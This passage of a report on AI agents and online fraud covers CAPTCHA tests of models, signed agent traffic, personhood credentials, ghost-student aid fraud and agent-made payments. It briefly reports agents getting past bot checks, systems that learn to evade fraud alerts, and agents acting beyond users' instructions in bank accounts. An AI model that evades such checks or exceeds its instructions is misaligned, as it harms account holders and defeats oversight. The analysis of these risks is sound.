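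The models did worse under harder conditions. Opus fell to 79.2% on pages cluttered with irrelevant or misleading content, and to 62% on harder versions of five of the puzzles. The largest drop came when Song and colleagues accepted a correct answer only if the recorded actions were consistent with actually solving the puzzle. On the eight kinds of puzzle that allowed this check, Opus fell from 88% to 23.8%. Gemini did best under this rule, with 45%.

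How a visitor solves a puzzle may therefore be more informative than the answer. This fits the earlier finding that typing and mouse movement revealed all seven agents on a test site. But I would not rely on the 45% figure for long, because Song and colleagues tested models from early 2026 or before, and current ones are much better at operating a screen. The checks were also simplified versions of commercial ones, which may be harder to pass.

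Even a CAPTCHA that no software could solve would show, at best, that a human took part for a few seconds. It would prove little about who uses the account afterwards. Adler and colleagues note that bot operators already pay people a fraction of a cent to solve each puzzle. Such a CAPTCHA would also stop the library member's honest agent as readily as a fraudster's.

A phone or card check adds a cost to opening an account, but it doesn't prove that the new user is a different person from the last one, because one person can obtain many numbers. Agents have affected these checks less than CAPTCHAs, because an agent can easily type in a code but somebody still has to pay for the number. Raising the cost makes honest people pay more too. Adler and colleagues point out that a subscription fee falls hardest on people with low incomes and does little to deter a very profitable fraud.

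A document check ties the account to a legal person, whom a court can hold responsible. Generated images undermine these checks more than agents do. According to FedPayments Improvement, criminals can now generate convincing driving licences, passports and utility bills, as well as selfies and videos that pass the checks for bank accounts, loans and credit cards. These fakes can fool human reviewers as well as software. Official American guidance had suggested asking applicants on a video call to move their heads, to prove the video was live. Adler and colleagues warned in 2024 that generated faces could increasingly do this too.

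Financial institutions have responded by checking documents for signs that software made them. This may stop working with the next generation of image models. Checking the details against the issuer's records seems more durable, because even a perfect fake licence does not create a record in the government's database. But synthetic identities are harder to catch this way, since some of their details are real and will match.

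FedPayments Improvement also cites a report that synthetic identity fraud rose eightfold in 2025. Better detection may explain part of the rise, and the figure doesn't measure how much of the fraud involved AI.

### Signing an agent's requests

The operator of an honest agent wants websites to recognise the agent, but many agents currently identify themselves with a line of text that any other program can copy. Meunier and Major (2026), in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, propose a cryptographic signature instead. Meunier works at Cloudflare and Major at Google. Their proposal is not yet a standard. It became a working-group draft on September 1, 2026, at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops technical standards for the internet.

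The operator keeps a secret key and publishes a matching public key at a web address. Each request from the agent carries that address and a signature made with the secret key. The website receiving the request fetches the public key and checks the signature. A valid signature shows that someone with the matching secret key signed the request. A copied signature could work again until it expires, so the draft recommends that signatures expire within 24 hours.

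A site can then tell that today's agent comes from the same source as the one that behaved well last month. Meunier and Major state that a valid signature does not show who operates the agent, whether it is benign or whether anyone authorised the request. They also acknowledge that an operator can abandon one address and set up another. Accounts that are easy to replace pose the same problem. A site can distrust addresses it has never seen, which makes a good record valuable, but it will then distrust honest newcomers too.

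A related draft, the IETF's *Registry and Signature Agent card for Web Bot Auth* (2026), would attach more information to the address. The operator would publish a card giving the agent's identity, purpose, expected number of requests and keys. A site could then check the agent's behaviour against the card and notice, for example, that an agent described as a shopping assistant is opening accounts all night. Operators fill in their own cards, so they could still describe an agent falsely, but the card would make this easier to expose.

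Cloudflare reports that Amazon wants each customer of AgentCore, its service for running agents, to sign their own requests, so that sites can tell the customers' agents apart instead of treating them all as one visitor. This method does not identify individual users. To find the person responsible for a false loan application, a lender would have to trace the signature to the agent's operator and then ask which customer had sent the agent. Courts already identify the owners of anonymous email accounts in much the same way.

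Signed traffic can identify the person behind an agent only if the agent's operator knows who its customer is. If the customer opened the account with a false name and a stolen card, the signature leads to the account but not to the person who opened it. A fraudster who runs an open model on his own computer has no outside operator. Signed traffic is therefore most useful for holding ordinary users to account, including those whose agents lie without being told to.

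### Proving personhood without a name

Adler and colleagues propose a credential that lets people show a website that they are real without revealing anything else. They require that an issuer give each person at most one credential, and that nobody be able to trace or link what the person does with it, even if the issuer and the websites pool their records.

A person first enrols with an issuer, such as a government that offers a credential to everyone with a tax number. The issuer has to rely on something that happened offline, such as a visit to an office or the original application for a passport. The person's phone then stores the credential, which contains a secret number s. When she signs up to a website d, the phone can compute a pseudonym

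$$P = F(s, d)$$

where F is a function that nobody can practically run backwards. The same person always gets the same P on the same site, so the site notices if she tries to register twice. On another site she gets a different P, and without s nobody can connect the two. The phone also sends a zero-knowledge proof, a piece of mathematics that convinces the site that P came from a valid credential without revealing which one.

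The site can now give one free trial per person, and a ban also covers that person's later attempts to sign up. In 2024, Adler and colleagues argued that AI cannot get round these limits because it cannot turn up in person or forge advanced cryptography. Designers will need to keep checking the claim about cryptography as AI gets better at mathematics.

The credential limits how many accounts a person can have but does not stop the person from using them to deceive. For example, a user can verify a dating profile and then let an agent run it. Adler and colleagues accept this but reply that someone with one deceptive profile can do much less harm than someone with thousands.

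People could also attach the credential to their agents. A marketplace would then know that a buyer's agent acts for a real person, and that five apparently separate bidders belong to the same person. If an agent causes harm and its owner does nothing, the site can suspend the owner's right to send verified agents. A cheated seller still could not sue the owner, because the credential conceals the owner's name. A lender would also need more than proof that the applicant exists, because it needs to know whom to pursue for the debt.

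### Privacy and exclusion

Many people will not believe that a government-issued credential hides their activity from the government. A properly built system gives the issuer no record to hand over, but most users cannot check whether a system is properly built. Adler and colleagues concede that fear of exposure alone may stop people from speaking freely. A dishonest website could also pretend that a credential needs renewing and ask for a photograph of the user's passport. The credential also does not prevent the ordinary tracking that already takes place between websites.

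Their best reply is that if websites can no longer tell people from software, many will probably demand identity documents, which expose far more personal information than a credential would. This is convincing for a site that would otherwise ask for a passport, but much less so for a small forum that now asks for nothing and copes well enough with spam.

The risk of excluding people is harder to address. Around 850 million people have no official identity document, so a credential based on such documents would shut them out. Refugees may struggle to get or keep a credential, and anyone can lose the phone that holds one. Adler and colleagues suggest having several kinds of issuer, providing ways to recover a lost credential, and using credentials for extra features instead of basic access. They add that credentials might help some of the 3.3 billion people who lack a digital identity for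 online transactions, if the credentials are easier to get than existing digital identities.

An optional credential may become necessary in practice. Adler and colleagues argue that voluntary verification can work for AI agents because owners with nothing to hide will verify theirs, which makes unverified agents look suspicious. The same reasoning applies to people, because once most users of a site have verified themselves, others will start to distrust anyone who hasn't, including people who were unable to.

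### Renting out a credential

Fraudsters can still use a credential that AI cannot forge if they can buy it from its owner. Ohlhaver, Nikulin and Berman (2024), in *Compressed to 0*, studied such purchases on a large scale on Idena, a blockchain launched in 2019 that paid rewards to each verified human. Every one to three weeks, all participants had to solve six picture puzzles at the same time and within two minutes, so hardly anyone could pass for several people. The puzzles kept bots from creating accounts throughout the study period.

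Idena also made accounts risky to buy. It locked away a fifth of each account's earnings, and a seller could destroy the account after the sale by withdrawing that money. So operators instead took control of people's keys and, at best, paid them to keep turning up for the puzzles. Rewards as low as $2 to $14 per round made this worthwhile. By May 2022, 23 operators controlled at least 40% of the accounts, and three of them controlled about 19%. Nikulin founded Idena and Berman holds its tokens, so neither had an obvious reason to exaggerate the failure.

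Adler and colleagues recommend expiry dates or regular renewal to discourage people from transferring credentials, but Idena required regular renewal, and operators paid people to complete it. Idena paid every verified account, which gave operators a steady income to share with those people. A credential that only lets its owner join a forum would be worth less to rent, because rental value depends on B, the benefit a site attaches to each person. The sites with the most generous offers would therefore attract the most renting.

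Even so, renting a person's credential probably costs more than the 26 cents for a phone check in the United States. The supply of credentials is also limited, and once a site bans a rented one, it can't be used there again. The person who rented it out loses access to the site too, and may have needed the money and not fully understood the risk.

### Who decides which agents and people get in

If most sites accept only recognised agents, whoever keeps the list of them becomes very powerful. Tech Policy Press' *Cloudflare's Troubling Shift From Guardian to Gatekeeper* points out that Cloudflare already maintains a list of AI bots to block, updates it on its own authority, and also has an AI business. A new company whose agent competes with one of Cloudflare's partners might reasonably worry that its agent will be blocked.

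The working group behind signed traffic listed avoiding choke points, and avoiding barriers for bots and sites, among its considerations in slides from an early IETF meeting. The draft lets any operator publish a key without asking permission, and each site decides what to do with the signature. Cloudflare has proposed registries that anyone can compile and any site can import. These measures protect well against a formal monopoly, but less well against control becoming concentrated through convenience, since the owner of a small website is likely to use whatever list her provider switches on.

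Issuers of personhood credentials would have similar power over people. A hostile government could refuse credentials to dissidents, and a private issuer might have its own financial interests. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, co-founded the company behind World ID, a personhood credential system that began as part of a cryptocurrency project. Several people who wrote *Personhood credentials* worked at OpenAI, though they state that they endorse no particular system.

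Adler and colleagues propose having several issuers so that nobody depends on one, but this weakens the limit on accounts. If a site accepts m issuers and allows k accounts per credential, one person can open up to mk accounts. With ten issuers and one account per credential, a person can claim ten free trials, which most companies could tolerate, but can also vote ten times.

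## Applications for loans and student aid

Lenders and governments usually check applications for loans and grants more closely than marketplaces check sign-ups, because an approved application gives a fraudster money directly, while a marketplace account only gives him a place to look for victims. The best-documented example of application fraud is in American student aid, which criminals have stolen on a large scale by enrolling students who don't exist. US officials have blamed "AI bots" for much of this. The thefts are well established, but there is little evidence that agents carried them out.

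### From application to payment

Anyone who lends or gives out money has to decide who the applicant is, whether she qualifies, whether she can repay a loan, and which account should receive the money. A bank might check her passport, confirm that she lives in the country, compare her stated income with her payslips, and make sure the account is in her name. Each decision relies on information that somebody can falsify or get wrong.

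| | What is wrong | Which decision it affects | Who bears the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity theft | A thief applies with a real person's details | Identity | The victim, until she proves that the debt isn't hers, and then the lender |
| Synthetic identity | The applicant is partly invented | Identity | The lender, which has nobody to pursue |
| False statement | A real applicant lies, for example about her income | Eligibility or ability to repay | The lender, if she doesn't repay |
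| Honest error by an agent | The agent misreads a payslip or tax form | Eligibility or ability to repay | Either side, since the error may raise or lower the amount |

An agent could fill in the form in all four cases. Liability depends partly on whether a wrong income figure was a lie or came from a misread payslip, but the lender sees only the form, not the record of the agent's run.

### How a ghost student collects aid

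A student applies for federal aid in the United States by filling in the Free Application for Federal Student Aid, or FAFSA. She may then receive a Pell Grant, which she doesn't have to repay, and federal loans. Most undergraduates can get these loans without a credit check, so the government hardly considers their ability to repay. Her college receives the money, deducts tuition and fees, and passes the rest on to her for living costs.

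A ghost student is an enrolment with no real student behind it. A fraudster applies to a college and for financial aid, usually in the name of an identity theft victim, and stays enrolled long enough to collect the aid left over after tuition. Community colleges, which offer two-year courses, are the main target. They accept all applicants, as the security expert Bruce Schneier notes in *Fake Student Fraud in Community Colleges* (2025). Their low tuition also leaves more aid to pay out to the student, according to the Associated Press investigation *California woman enrolled in college by scammers using AI to collect $9,000* (Lurye, 2025).

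Students in online courses did not have to attend in person. The California Community Colleges Chancellor's Office, which oversees the state's 116 community colleges, attributes an "unprecedented increase" in fraudulent applications to the rapid move online during the pandemic and to changes in government policy. The US Department of Education says that under the previous administration fewer than 1% of students had to verify their identity after submitting the FAFSA. The Department has a political interest in blaming its predecessors, but the victims' accounts suggest that many thieves faced no serious check.

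Heather Brady of San Francisco learned of the fraud when a police officer came to ask whether she had applied to a college in Arizona. She then found that somebody had borrowed more than $9,000 in her name for courses in California. Brittnee Nelson, who runs a cleaning business in Louisiana and never went to college, needed two years to get fraudulent loans removed from her record.

### What the official figures measure

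The U.S. Department of Education (2025) announced in December 2025 that it had prevented $1 billion in student aid fraud since January. The department said the attempts came from groups including international fraud rings and "AI bots pretending to be students".

The announcement doesn't explain how the Department calculated the sum. A prevented loss is harder to measure than a payment because it depends on what would have happened without the check. In one recent prosecution, the defendant allegedly received more than 700 refunds worth $1.44 million, or about $2,060 each. California's community colleges reported 1.2 million fraudulent applications in 2024. At $2,060 per application, they could have claimed to have prevented about $2.5 billion of fraud that year, although many of the applications would probably have failed anyway. The Department's figure is best read as an estimate of the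 money at risk.

The Department also says it discovered nearly $90 million that the government had already paid out. This figure comes from payment records, so it is firmer, but not all of it is fraud. An earlier 2025 release from the U.S. Department of Education describes the money as going to "ineligible recipients" and breaks it down:

- more than $30 million to people listed as dead, over three years
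- about $10 million in loans that a routine eligibility check would have stopped
- nearly $40 million in loans and $6 million in Pell Grants to ineligible people, found in a review of identity checks

Some of this may be administrative error. The earlier release doesn't mention bots, but in December the Department said that more than $40 million had gone to "companies using bots disguised as fake students". This is very probably the same money as in the last item. The Department may have learned more in the meantime, but the December announcement includes no evidence for the new description.

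The counts of flagged applicants include suspected fraud that has not been confirmed. The Department began a nationwide identity check in June 2025 and flagged almost 150,000 suspect identities in the first week. allAfrica's *Kenya* (2026) reports that by October 2026 a federal investigation called Operation Ghostbusters had identified 830,840 potentially fraudulent student aid accounts, associated with nearly $130 million.

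Officials have stated the $130 million figure with increasing certainty. TechSpot's *"Ghost students" stole millions in federal aid* (2026) reports that in October the Justice Department gave it as the approximate loss if every one of those accounts was a ghost student. Three weeks later, an FBI official said the accounts had stolen more than $130 million, according to ABC News' *'It's appalling': Feds ramp up investigations of 'ghost student' fraud* (2026). Investigators had identified losses of $32 million, though they believed the true total was substantially higher. The first five defendants were accused of taking a combined $2.9 million, according to ABC News' *Feds charge 5 people as part of alleged sprawling 'ghost students' probe* (2026).

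### Nine dollars per application

Lurye obtained California colleges' fraud reports for 2024 through a public records request. The reports recorded 1.2 million fraudulent applications, 223,000 suspected fake enrolments, and at least $11.1 million in stolen aid that the colleges could not recover.

Other sources broadly agree. *Chancellor Martinez and Dr. Kim on Combatting Fraudulent Enrollment*, from RSCCD, one of the state's college districts, gives the same number of applications, though it may be based on the same reports. *California community colleges reported nearly $10.3 million in financial aid fraud* (Mitri, 2025) gives a slightly lower loss. *Inside the growing student loan fraud scam and what's being done* (Blake, 2026) puts the loss at about $13 million, including $3 million in state money. The California State Auditor's *California Community Colleges* describes a planned independent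 count of fictitious students for each year since 2020, which was due in autumn 2026.

A loss of $11.1 million across 1.2 million applications is $9.25 per application. The other two loss figures give $8.60 and $10.80, so "about $9" is reasonably robust.

In terms of the earlier formula for a fraudster's expected profit, pV − c, this is an estimate of pV, the average return before costs. If a successful application brings in about $2,060, as in the recent prosecution, the success rate is

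$$p \approx \frac{9.25}{2060} \approx 0.45\%$$

or about one application in 220. About one suspected enrolment in 40 would have led to a payment. The $2,060 comes from a different set of thefts, so these rates are only approximate.

The average application is profitable only if it costs less than $9.25. The fraudsters would have lost money at the earlier illustration's assumed cost of $20 per attempt for an identity, an account and the withdrawal. They probably spread their costs over several applications per identity. According to The Decoder's *Generative AI turns identity theft into an industrial-scale operation*, the reporter Jennah Haque found that somebody had submitted 13 college applications in her name. Spread over 13 applications, a $20 identity costs about $1.50 per application.

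Labour also matters more here than in that illustration, which allowed 78 seconds for a form. If a worker paid $10 an hour took an hour to apply to a college and complete the FAFSA, the wages alone would exceed the average return. A fraudster who automated the form could fail more than 200 times for every success without losing money. The low average return is good evidence that many of the applications were cheap to make, but it doesn't show why.

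The average also combines very different kinds of fraud. Emmanuel Finnih, a former adjunct professor in Texas, submitted more than 100 applications over about five years and obtained $921,189, according to the Dallas Express' *Nigerian-Born Former Texas Professor Gets 78 Months For $921,000 Student Aid Fraud* (2026).

| Case | Attempts | Money | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| California applications, 2024 | 1.2 million | $11.1 million | $9.25 |
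| California suspected enrolments, 2024 | 223,000 | $11.1 million | $50 |
| Federal aid accounts flagged by October 2026 | 830,840 | Up to about $130 million | $156 |
| Finnih's applications | More than 100 | $921,189 | About $9,200 |

Finnih obtained roughly 1,000 times as much per application as the California average. He controlled the addresses, phone numbers and email accounts that the colleges used, and targeted some victims for several years. A few careful offenders like him may have taken much of California's $11.1 million, while most of the 1.2 million applications yielded nothing.

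The true return may be higher than $9.25, because the colleges could count only the thefts they discovered. Some applicants also wanted a college email address, which is valuable to scammers because it makes them look like real students, according to The Week's *'Ghost students' are stealing millions in student aid*.

### Whether "AI bots" did it

The word "bot" can mean a script that submits forms in bulk, a chatbot that writes an essay for a person to hand in, or an agent that handles an enrolment from the first form to the last assignment. Only the last would be fraud by a language model agent, the new development this report covers.

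TechSpot reported that officials at a Justice Department press conference in October 2026 said fraudsters use AI to fill out applications, complete coursework and sometimes create the appearance of a person in an online class. The officials did not say which systems the fraudsters had used or how much of the work people had done themselves.

The criminal cases may never show how anybody filled in the forms. The charges are theft of government property, aggravated identity theft and conspiracy to commit wire fraud, and a prosecutor can prove all of them without that evidence.

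The published allegations mostly concern people and bank accounts. In Nebraska, prosecutors accuse Francis Mogambi, a nursing assistant, of using stolen identities, keeping 30% of the money and sending the rest to associates in Kenya. His roommate, whom Mogambi allegedly tried to recruit, reported him to the authorities. Mogambi has pleaded not guilty. In New Jersey, three defendants allegedly received more than $1 million through American bank accounts, took a share and passed on the rest. On December 5, McClallen (2026) reported in *Operation Ghostbusters* five arrests in Kenya over an alleged $1.8 million. People still seem to have been essential for receiving the money, whatever software did earlier.

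People ran similar frauds long before agents existed. In May 2026 the U.S. Department of Justice described a $16 million scheme in Detroit that created more than 1,000 fake students over a decade. In another Detroit case, a woman applied for aid for more than 80 people between 2015 and 2025 and did their online coursework herself, according to The College Investor. Mwakilishi, a Kenyan news site, reports that fraudsters paid academic writers in Kenya small fees to attend classes and complete assignments.

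Large numbers of applications aren't evidence of agents either, because the college application portal is one known form that a script could fill in repeatedly. A financial aid employee did tell Haque that so many applications in such a short time would be nearly impossible without AI. But in 2021, before ChatGPT was released in November 2022, the California chancellor's office already suspected that about 20% of applicants were fraudulent (CalMatters, 2025). The suspected share rose to about 25% by January 2024 and 34% by spring 2025, but colleges were also getting better at detecting fraud.

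Language models probably did help fraudsters with coursework, which is partial automation in the terms used earlier. In one of Lurye's examples, an energy management class at De Anza College had an assignment meant to prove that its students were real, and someone submitted work in the name of Wayne Chaw, who had never signed up. Lurye thinks a chatbot probably wrote it. A teacher could once expose a ghost student by asking for a paragraph of writing, since a script couldn't produce one and a hired writer cost money. A chatbot writes it for almost nothing, so a fraudster can keep more ghost students enrolled for longer.

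Agents can now fill in many of these forms, so some fraudsters may be using agents. Better evidence would include an AI developer's logs, the contents of a seized computer, or a college's records of how applicants typed and moved through its website. Without such evidence, I would not attribute any particular share of the losses to agents.

### Identity screening since 2026

The first federal response was a temporary rule in June 2025. The Education Department told colleges to check government-issued identification from about 125,000 first-time aid applicants for the summer term.

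On April 27, 2026, the Department moved the check into the FAFSA itself, which now evaluates each applicant's risk of identity fraud in real time. Applicants above a certain risk level must show government-issued identification and pass a live camera check before they can receive aid, according to Bloomberg Government's *Education Department Initiates Student Aid Fraud Detection Tool* (2026). The Department also began using the tool to review all forms already submitted for the 2026–27 academic year.

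The U.S. Department of Education estimated in its launch announcement that its efforts would save more than $1 billion during the year's applications. The results so far are fragmentary. The College Fix's *Trump admin caught $150 million in fraudulent student loans in past months* (2026) reported a much smaller sum in June, though for a shorter period. In September and October, investigators recommended that the Department disable the 830,840 suspect accounts.

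California offers better evidence that checks work, because its colleges report actual losses. They lost nearly $5.6 million in federal aid and more than $900,000 in state aid between January and March 2025. In spring 2026 they reported losing just under $1.5 million in federal aid and about $330,000 in state aid, according to Piedmont Exedra's *California community colleges crack down on fake students stealing financial aid* (2026). Combined losses fell by about 72%, although the two periods may not match exactly and colleges may discover more of the recent thefts later.

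Much of the fall in fraud probably came before the new federal screening could have had an effect. The chancellor's office attributes the fall to better filtering and new detection software. Agents became much more capable over the same year, but any help they gave fraudsters was too small to offset the colleges' defences. *Inside California community colleges' persistent struggle to stamp out financial aid fraud* (Burke and Willis, 2026) reports that fraudsters were still taking hundreds of thousands of dollars a month in May 2026, and that the most sophisticated kept finding new weaknesses.

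An identity check also does little to stop a real person who has agreed to take part in the fraud. None of the more than 80 people in the Detroit case intended to earn a degree, but they could presumably have shown genuine ID and matched the photo. To catch them, a college would have to notice that they were not studying, which is harder if a chatbot does their homework.

Checking where the money goes may be more reliable than judging individual applications. It is suspicious when one person's accounts receive more than 700 student refunds, however convincing each application looks. Operation Ghostbusters began when the Education Department's inspector general noticed unusual patterns in the aid data.

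### The cost to genuine applicants

The Department has announced how much fraud it expects to stop, but the public also needs to know how many honest students its checks block or delay. TechSpot reports concern about automated checks wrongly flagging real students. If ten million honest people applied and the checks wrongly flagged even 1% of them, 100,000 would have to prove who they were.

This might take most of them a few minutes. But aid goes largely to people with little money, some of whom have no current identification or no phone with a working camera, and a student who needs the money for rent may not be able to wait. Someone whose details a thief used to open one of the 830,840 accounts could also find, when she applies to college herself, that the Department has disabled an account in her name.

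If screening treats automated typing as a warning sign, it will flag students who ask an agent to fill in the form, even when every answer is true. It would be fairer to use this signal only to ask for more proof, not to reject the application.

California's chancellor, Sonya Christian, also proposed a "nominal fee" in 2025 to pay for stronger checks, according to GovTech. Fraudulent applications return $9.25 on average, so a $10 fee for every application would make the typical attempt unprofitable, even if labour were free. The fee would hardly deter someone like Finnih, who made about $9,200 per application, and fraudsters might pay it with stolen cards. Genuine applicants would also have to pay it, in a system that has tried to keep entry as open as possible. An identity check on suspicious applications is a greater burden but affects fewer people, so it seems preferable if the error rate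 is low.

### Consumer and business loans

Banks have more ways to stop a false application than the student aid system had. They check credit histories and usually ask for evidence of income, and they lose their own money if they are careless. Fraudsters who invent borrowers therefore often have to build up a credit history first. In what the industry calls a bust-out, the fraudster opens small credit lines in the invented borrower's name, uses them to get larger ones, spends up to the limits and disappears.

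This takes many months of repetitive work, some of which an agent could do cheaply. The Federal Reserve's FedPayments Improvement says that criminals already use AI to apply to many institutions at once and to imitate ordinary customers' activity in the resulting accounts. It also describes systems that learn which behaviour triggers fraud alerts and adjust accordingly.

That is a serious warning from a central bank, but FedPayments Improvement names no case, lender or loss to support it and gives no figures for business loans. It drew on interviews with industry experts, public research and its own staff's expertise, so it shows what specialists believe criminals are doing, which is weaker evidence than California's fraud reports.

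The other prominent figures come from companies that sell fraud protection, and they measure other things. A vice president at Experian, a credit bureau, told Bloomberg that AI played a part in 40% of the 5,000 data breaches his team handled in a year. Breaches supply fraudsters with identities, but the figure doesn't show how many loans they obtained with them. Experian also forecast that agents would become the main cause of breaches in 2026. TransUnion, another credit bureau, estimates annual fraud losses worldwide at more than $534 billion but doesn't separate out the losses involving AI.

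Synthetic borrowers are also harder to count than ghost students. When a thief borrows in a real person's name, the victim eventually complains, but an invented borrower leaves no such victim to report the fraud, so the bank may record the loss as an ordinary unpaid debt.

Lenders could record how each applicant types and moves the mouse, which can still reveal an agent, and then compare the default rates of loans that agents applied for with those of other loans. They would still have to work out which defaults came from fraud and which from bad luck. An agent's presence will also become a weaker sign of fraud as more honest borrowers use agents.

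## Purchases and payments made by agents

Many people who let an agent handle money are honest customers who want it to buy something. The shop and the bank still need to know that the customer agreed to pay, and they infer this from signs such as a click, a password or a fingerprint. An agent can produce several of these by itself, which makes them weaker evidence of what the customer wanted.

### From instruction to settlement

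Suppose a woman asks her agent to buy one concert ticket for $80. The agent finds the concert on a ticket site, chooses a seat, enters her details and presses "Place order". The site sends her card details through the card network to the issuer, the bank that gave her the card. The issuer approves or declines the charge within seconds. If it approves, it pays the ticket site's bank later, usually within a few days.

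| Stage | Who normally checks that the customer agreed | What changes with an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction | Nobody | The merchant and the issuer never see what she asked for |
| Login | The merchant | The agent may use a saved password or a session she left open |
| Order | The merchant, which treats the final click as agreement | The agent clicks |
| Card approval | The issuer, from the card details, her spending pattern and sometimes a request in her banking app | The agent can supply stored card details, but she normally has to answer the request in the app |
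| Settlement | Nobody | Nothing |
| Statement | The customer | She may learn here what the agent bought |

An approval request in the banking app is the best of these checks because it shows a person the amount and the merchant. UK and EU rules generally require two separate proofs of identity for online payments, such as a phone and a fingerprint, though they exempt many small or low-risk payments. The United States has no such general rule, so stored card details are often enough to complete a purchase. If the agent tried to buy four tickets by mistake, a request to approve $320 would alert the customer. Without that request, the purchase could pass every check before the customer receives the statement.

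### One ticket or four

A payment is authorised if the account holder, or someone she allowed to pay on her behalf, agreed to it. Otherwise it is unauthorised, as when a thief uses her card number. A payment that goes beyond an agent's instructions is harder to classify, because the account holder let the agent pay but did not ask for what it bought.

The woman who wanted one ticket and got four had agreed to spend $80, so the other $240 went beyond her instructions. If she had sent a human assistant with her card, agency law would distinguish his actual authority, based on what she told him, from his apparent authority, based on what she led the shop to believe. The shop could not have known about her one-ticket limit, so she would probably have to pay for all four and recover the $240 from the assistant. A software agent has no money, so she would have to claim against its developer, whose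 terms of service may limit what it owes her.

Suppose a man tells his agent to buy four tickets, fails to resell three of them, and then tells his bank he asked for only one. He authorised the payment, so lying to get a refund is fraud. But his bank sees the same evidence as the woman's bank: a $320 charge from the customer's usual device and a complaint about an agent. Only the original instruction distinguishes the two customers. The agent's developer may have a record of it, but the bank normally doesn't, and a customer who runs the agent on his own computer could alter the record before showing it to anyone. If a bank refunds the woman without seeing the instruction, it will have to refund the man as well.

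### Agents in bank accounts

Customers already let agents into their bank accounts, although most banks require customers to log in themselves. *Scoop* (Mills, 2026), an October report for the news site Axios, cites unnamed sources who said that major American banks were detecting agents inside customer accounts that the banks had not authorised. In most of these cases, the customer had delegated access by giving the agent their login and permission to use it.

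Some banks had also seen agents contact call centres or take actions that appeared to be independent of the user's instructions. This claim is more alarming but less certain, because Mills gives no figures for accounts or losses and reports that many banks can't tell whether a customer directed what an agent did. Suppose a customer asks her agent to avoid another overdraft fee, and it moves money out of her savings. The bank sees the same transfer whether she thinks this went far beyond what she asked or was the obvious solution.

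Morgan Stanley has begun blocking outside agents, and JPMorgan, Bank of America and Citi are restricting them. A Morgan Stanley spokesperson said the bank had not observed "rogue AI agents accessing our platforms". That is consistent with the block, since a bank can block agents that customers have sent without having seen one act on its own.

In September, six major banks warned that shopping agents could create new fraud, privacy and payment risks (Ofonagoro, 2026, *Six Banks Warn AI Shopping Agents Could Create New Fraud Risks*). Banks have a stake in this because they refund many unauthorised payments and prefer customers to manage their money in the bank's own app. Their warnings are good evidence that they are worried, but give little information about how much money agents have lost.

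Most banks allow agents read-only access, as they do for budgeting apps such as Quicken, or are moving towards it. An agent can then remind a customer about a bill but can't pay it. This limits the damage an agent can do, though customers who want the bill paid may go on sharing their passwords. UK and EU rules also let licensed firms start a payment from a customer's account with her consent, normally after she has confirmed the payment with her bank. An agent's developer would need a licence or a licensed partner to use this route.

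### When the customer agrees and the site refuses

Online shops can also forbid agents, as Amazon has done with the assistant in Comet, a browser made by the AI company Perplexity. The assistant can shop on sites where the user has an account. In *Demand to Cease and Desist* (Kaba, 2025), a lawyer for Amazon told Perplexity to stop using agents to "covertly intrude" into Amazon's websites. Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main American anti-hacking law, and a similar California law.

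Amazon argues that apps that buy from other businesses on a customer's behalf should "operate openly" and respect a business's decision not to take part, as food delivery apps do with restaurants. In its complaint, quoted by Educated Guesswork, Amazon adds that agents create risks for customers when they act inside password-protected accounts. According to Customer Experience Dive, Amazon also objects that agents often show the wrong prices and delivery estimates.

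Perplexity replies that the only relevant access to Amazon's servers was by its users, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). In its appeal brief, described in PPC Land's *Perplexity fights back*, Perplexity states that the assistant cannot log in to Amazon by itself and needs the user's manual authorisation for purchases. The brief also notes that Amazon acknowledged that its conditions of use bind its customers and not Perplexity. In a post quoted by Digital Commerce 360 (2025), Perplexity accused Amazon of a commercial motive, saying it was more interested in "serving you ads". That may be partly right, since an agent is a poor audience for advertisements, but a company with a commercial motive can also have a genuine security concern.

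An earlier case seemed to favour Amazon. In *Facebook v Power Ventures* (2016), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western United States, held that a platform could revoke a company's access even if users had willingly given the company their passwords (Jones Day, *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform*, 2026). In March 2026 a district court judge found the Perplexity case close but ordered the company to keep its assistant out of Amazon accounts. The Ninth Circuit soon paused that order and overturned it on August 4.

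Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) explains the court's reasoning. Comet runs on the user's computer. The assistant sends screenshots to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions, but only the user's browser communicates with Amazon. The CFAA applies to a person who "accesses" a computer without authorisation, and the court held that this person was the user and that the assistant, however advanced, was a tool. The judges also worried that Amazon's interpretation could expose ordinary users to criminal liability. According to Rijo's *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* (2026), Perplexity had compared the assistant to Apple's Safari browser filling in an address at checkout, but the court did not decide whether the comparison was fair.

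The court decided who had entered Amazon's site, but not whether a customer's permission overrides the site's refusal. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) stresses that the result depended on Comet's design and might differ for an agent whose developer's servers contact a shop directly. The court also left Amazon free to enforce its terms of service, which can be a serious threat. LinkedIn largely failed in its CFAA case against hiQ, a company that copied its public pages, but later obtained $500,000 and a permanent injunction after a judge found that hiQ had broken LinkedIn's user agreement.

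If it is the user who enters the site, she may also be the one who breaks its rules. Eric Goldman, who teaches internet law, raises this possibility in comments published with *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026). He says people may face legal trouble over ordinary browsing if courts enforce every site's restrictions, but that site owners also need some power to keep out hostile visitors.

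Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider the ruling, calling Perplexity's assistant "uniquely reckless", according to Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*. The court left its ruling in place on September 10, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

Amazon then turned to contract law. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) describes an amended complaint of September 21 that accuses Perplexity of misleading the appeals court. The accusation could matter a great deal if the disputed statement concerns how Comet connects to Amazon, because the ruling relied on a description of that connection.

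Amazon blocked Muse, Meta's personal agent, after Meta declined to remove Amazon from it. Amazon says Muse does not identify itself and appears to capture and store customers' credentials. When Meta launched Muse, it said the agent "has no visibility into people's passwords or payment methods" because it can use them from secure storage without seeing them.

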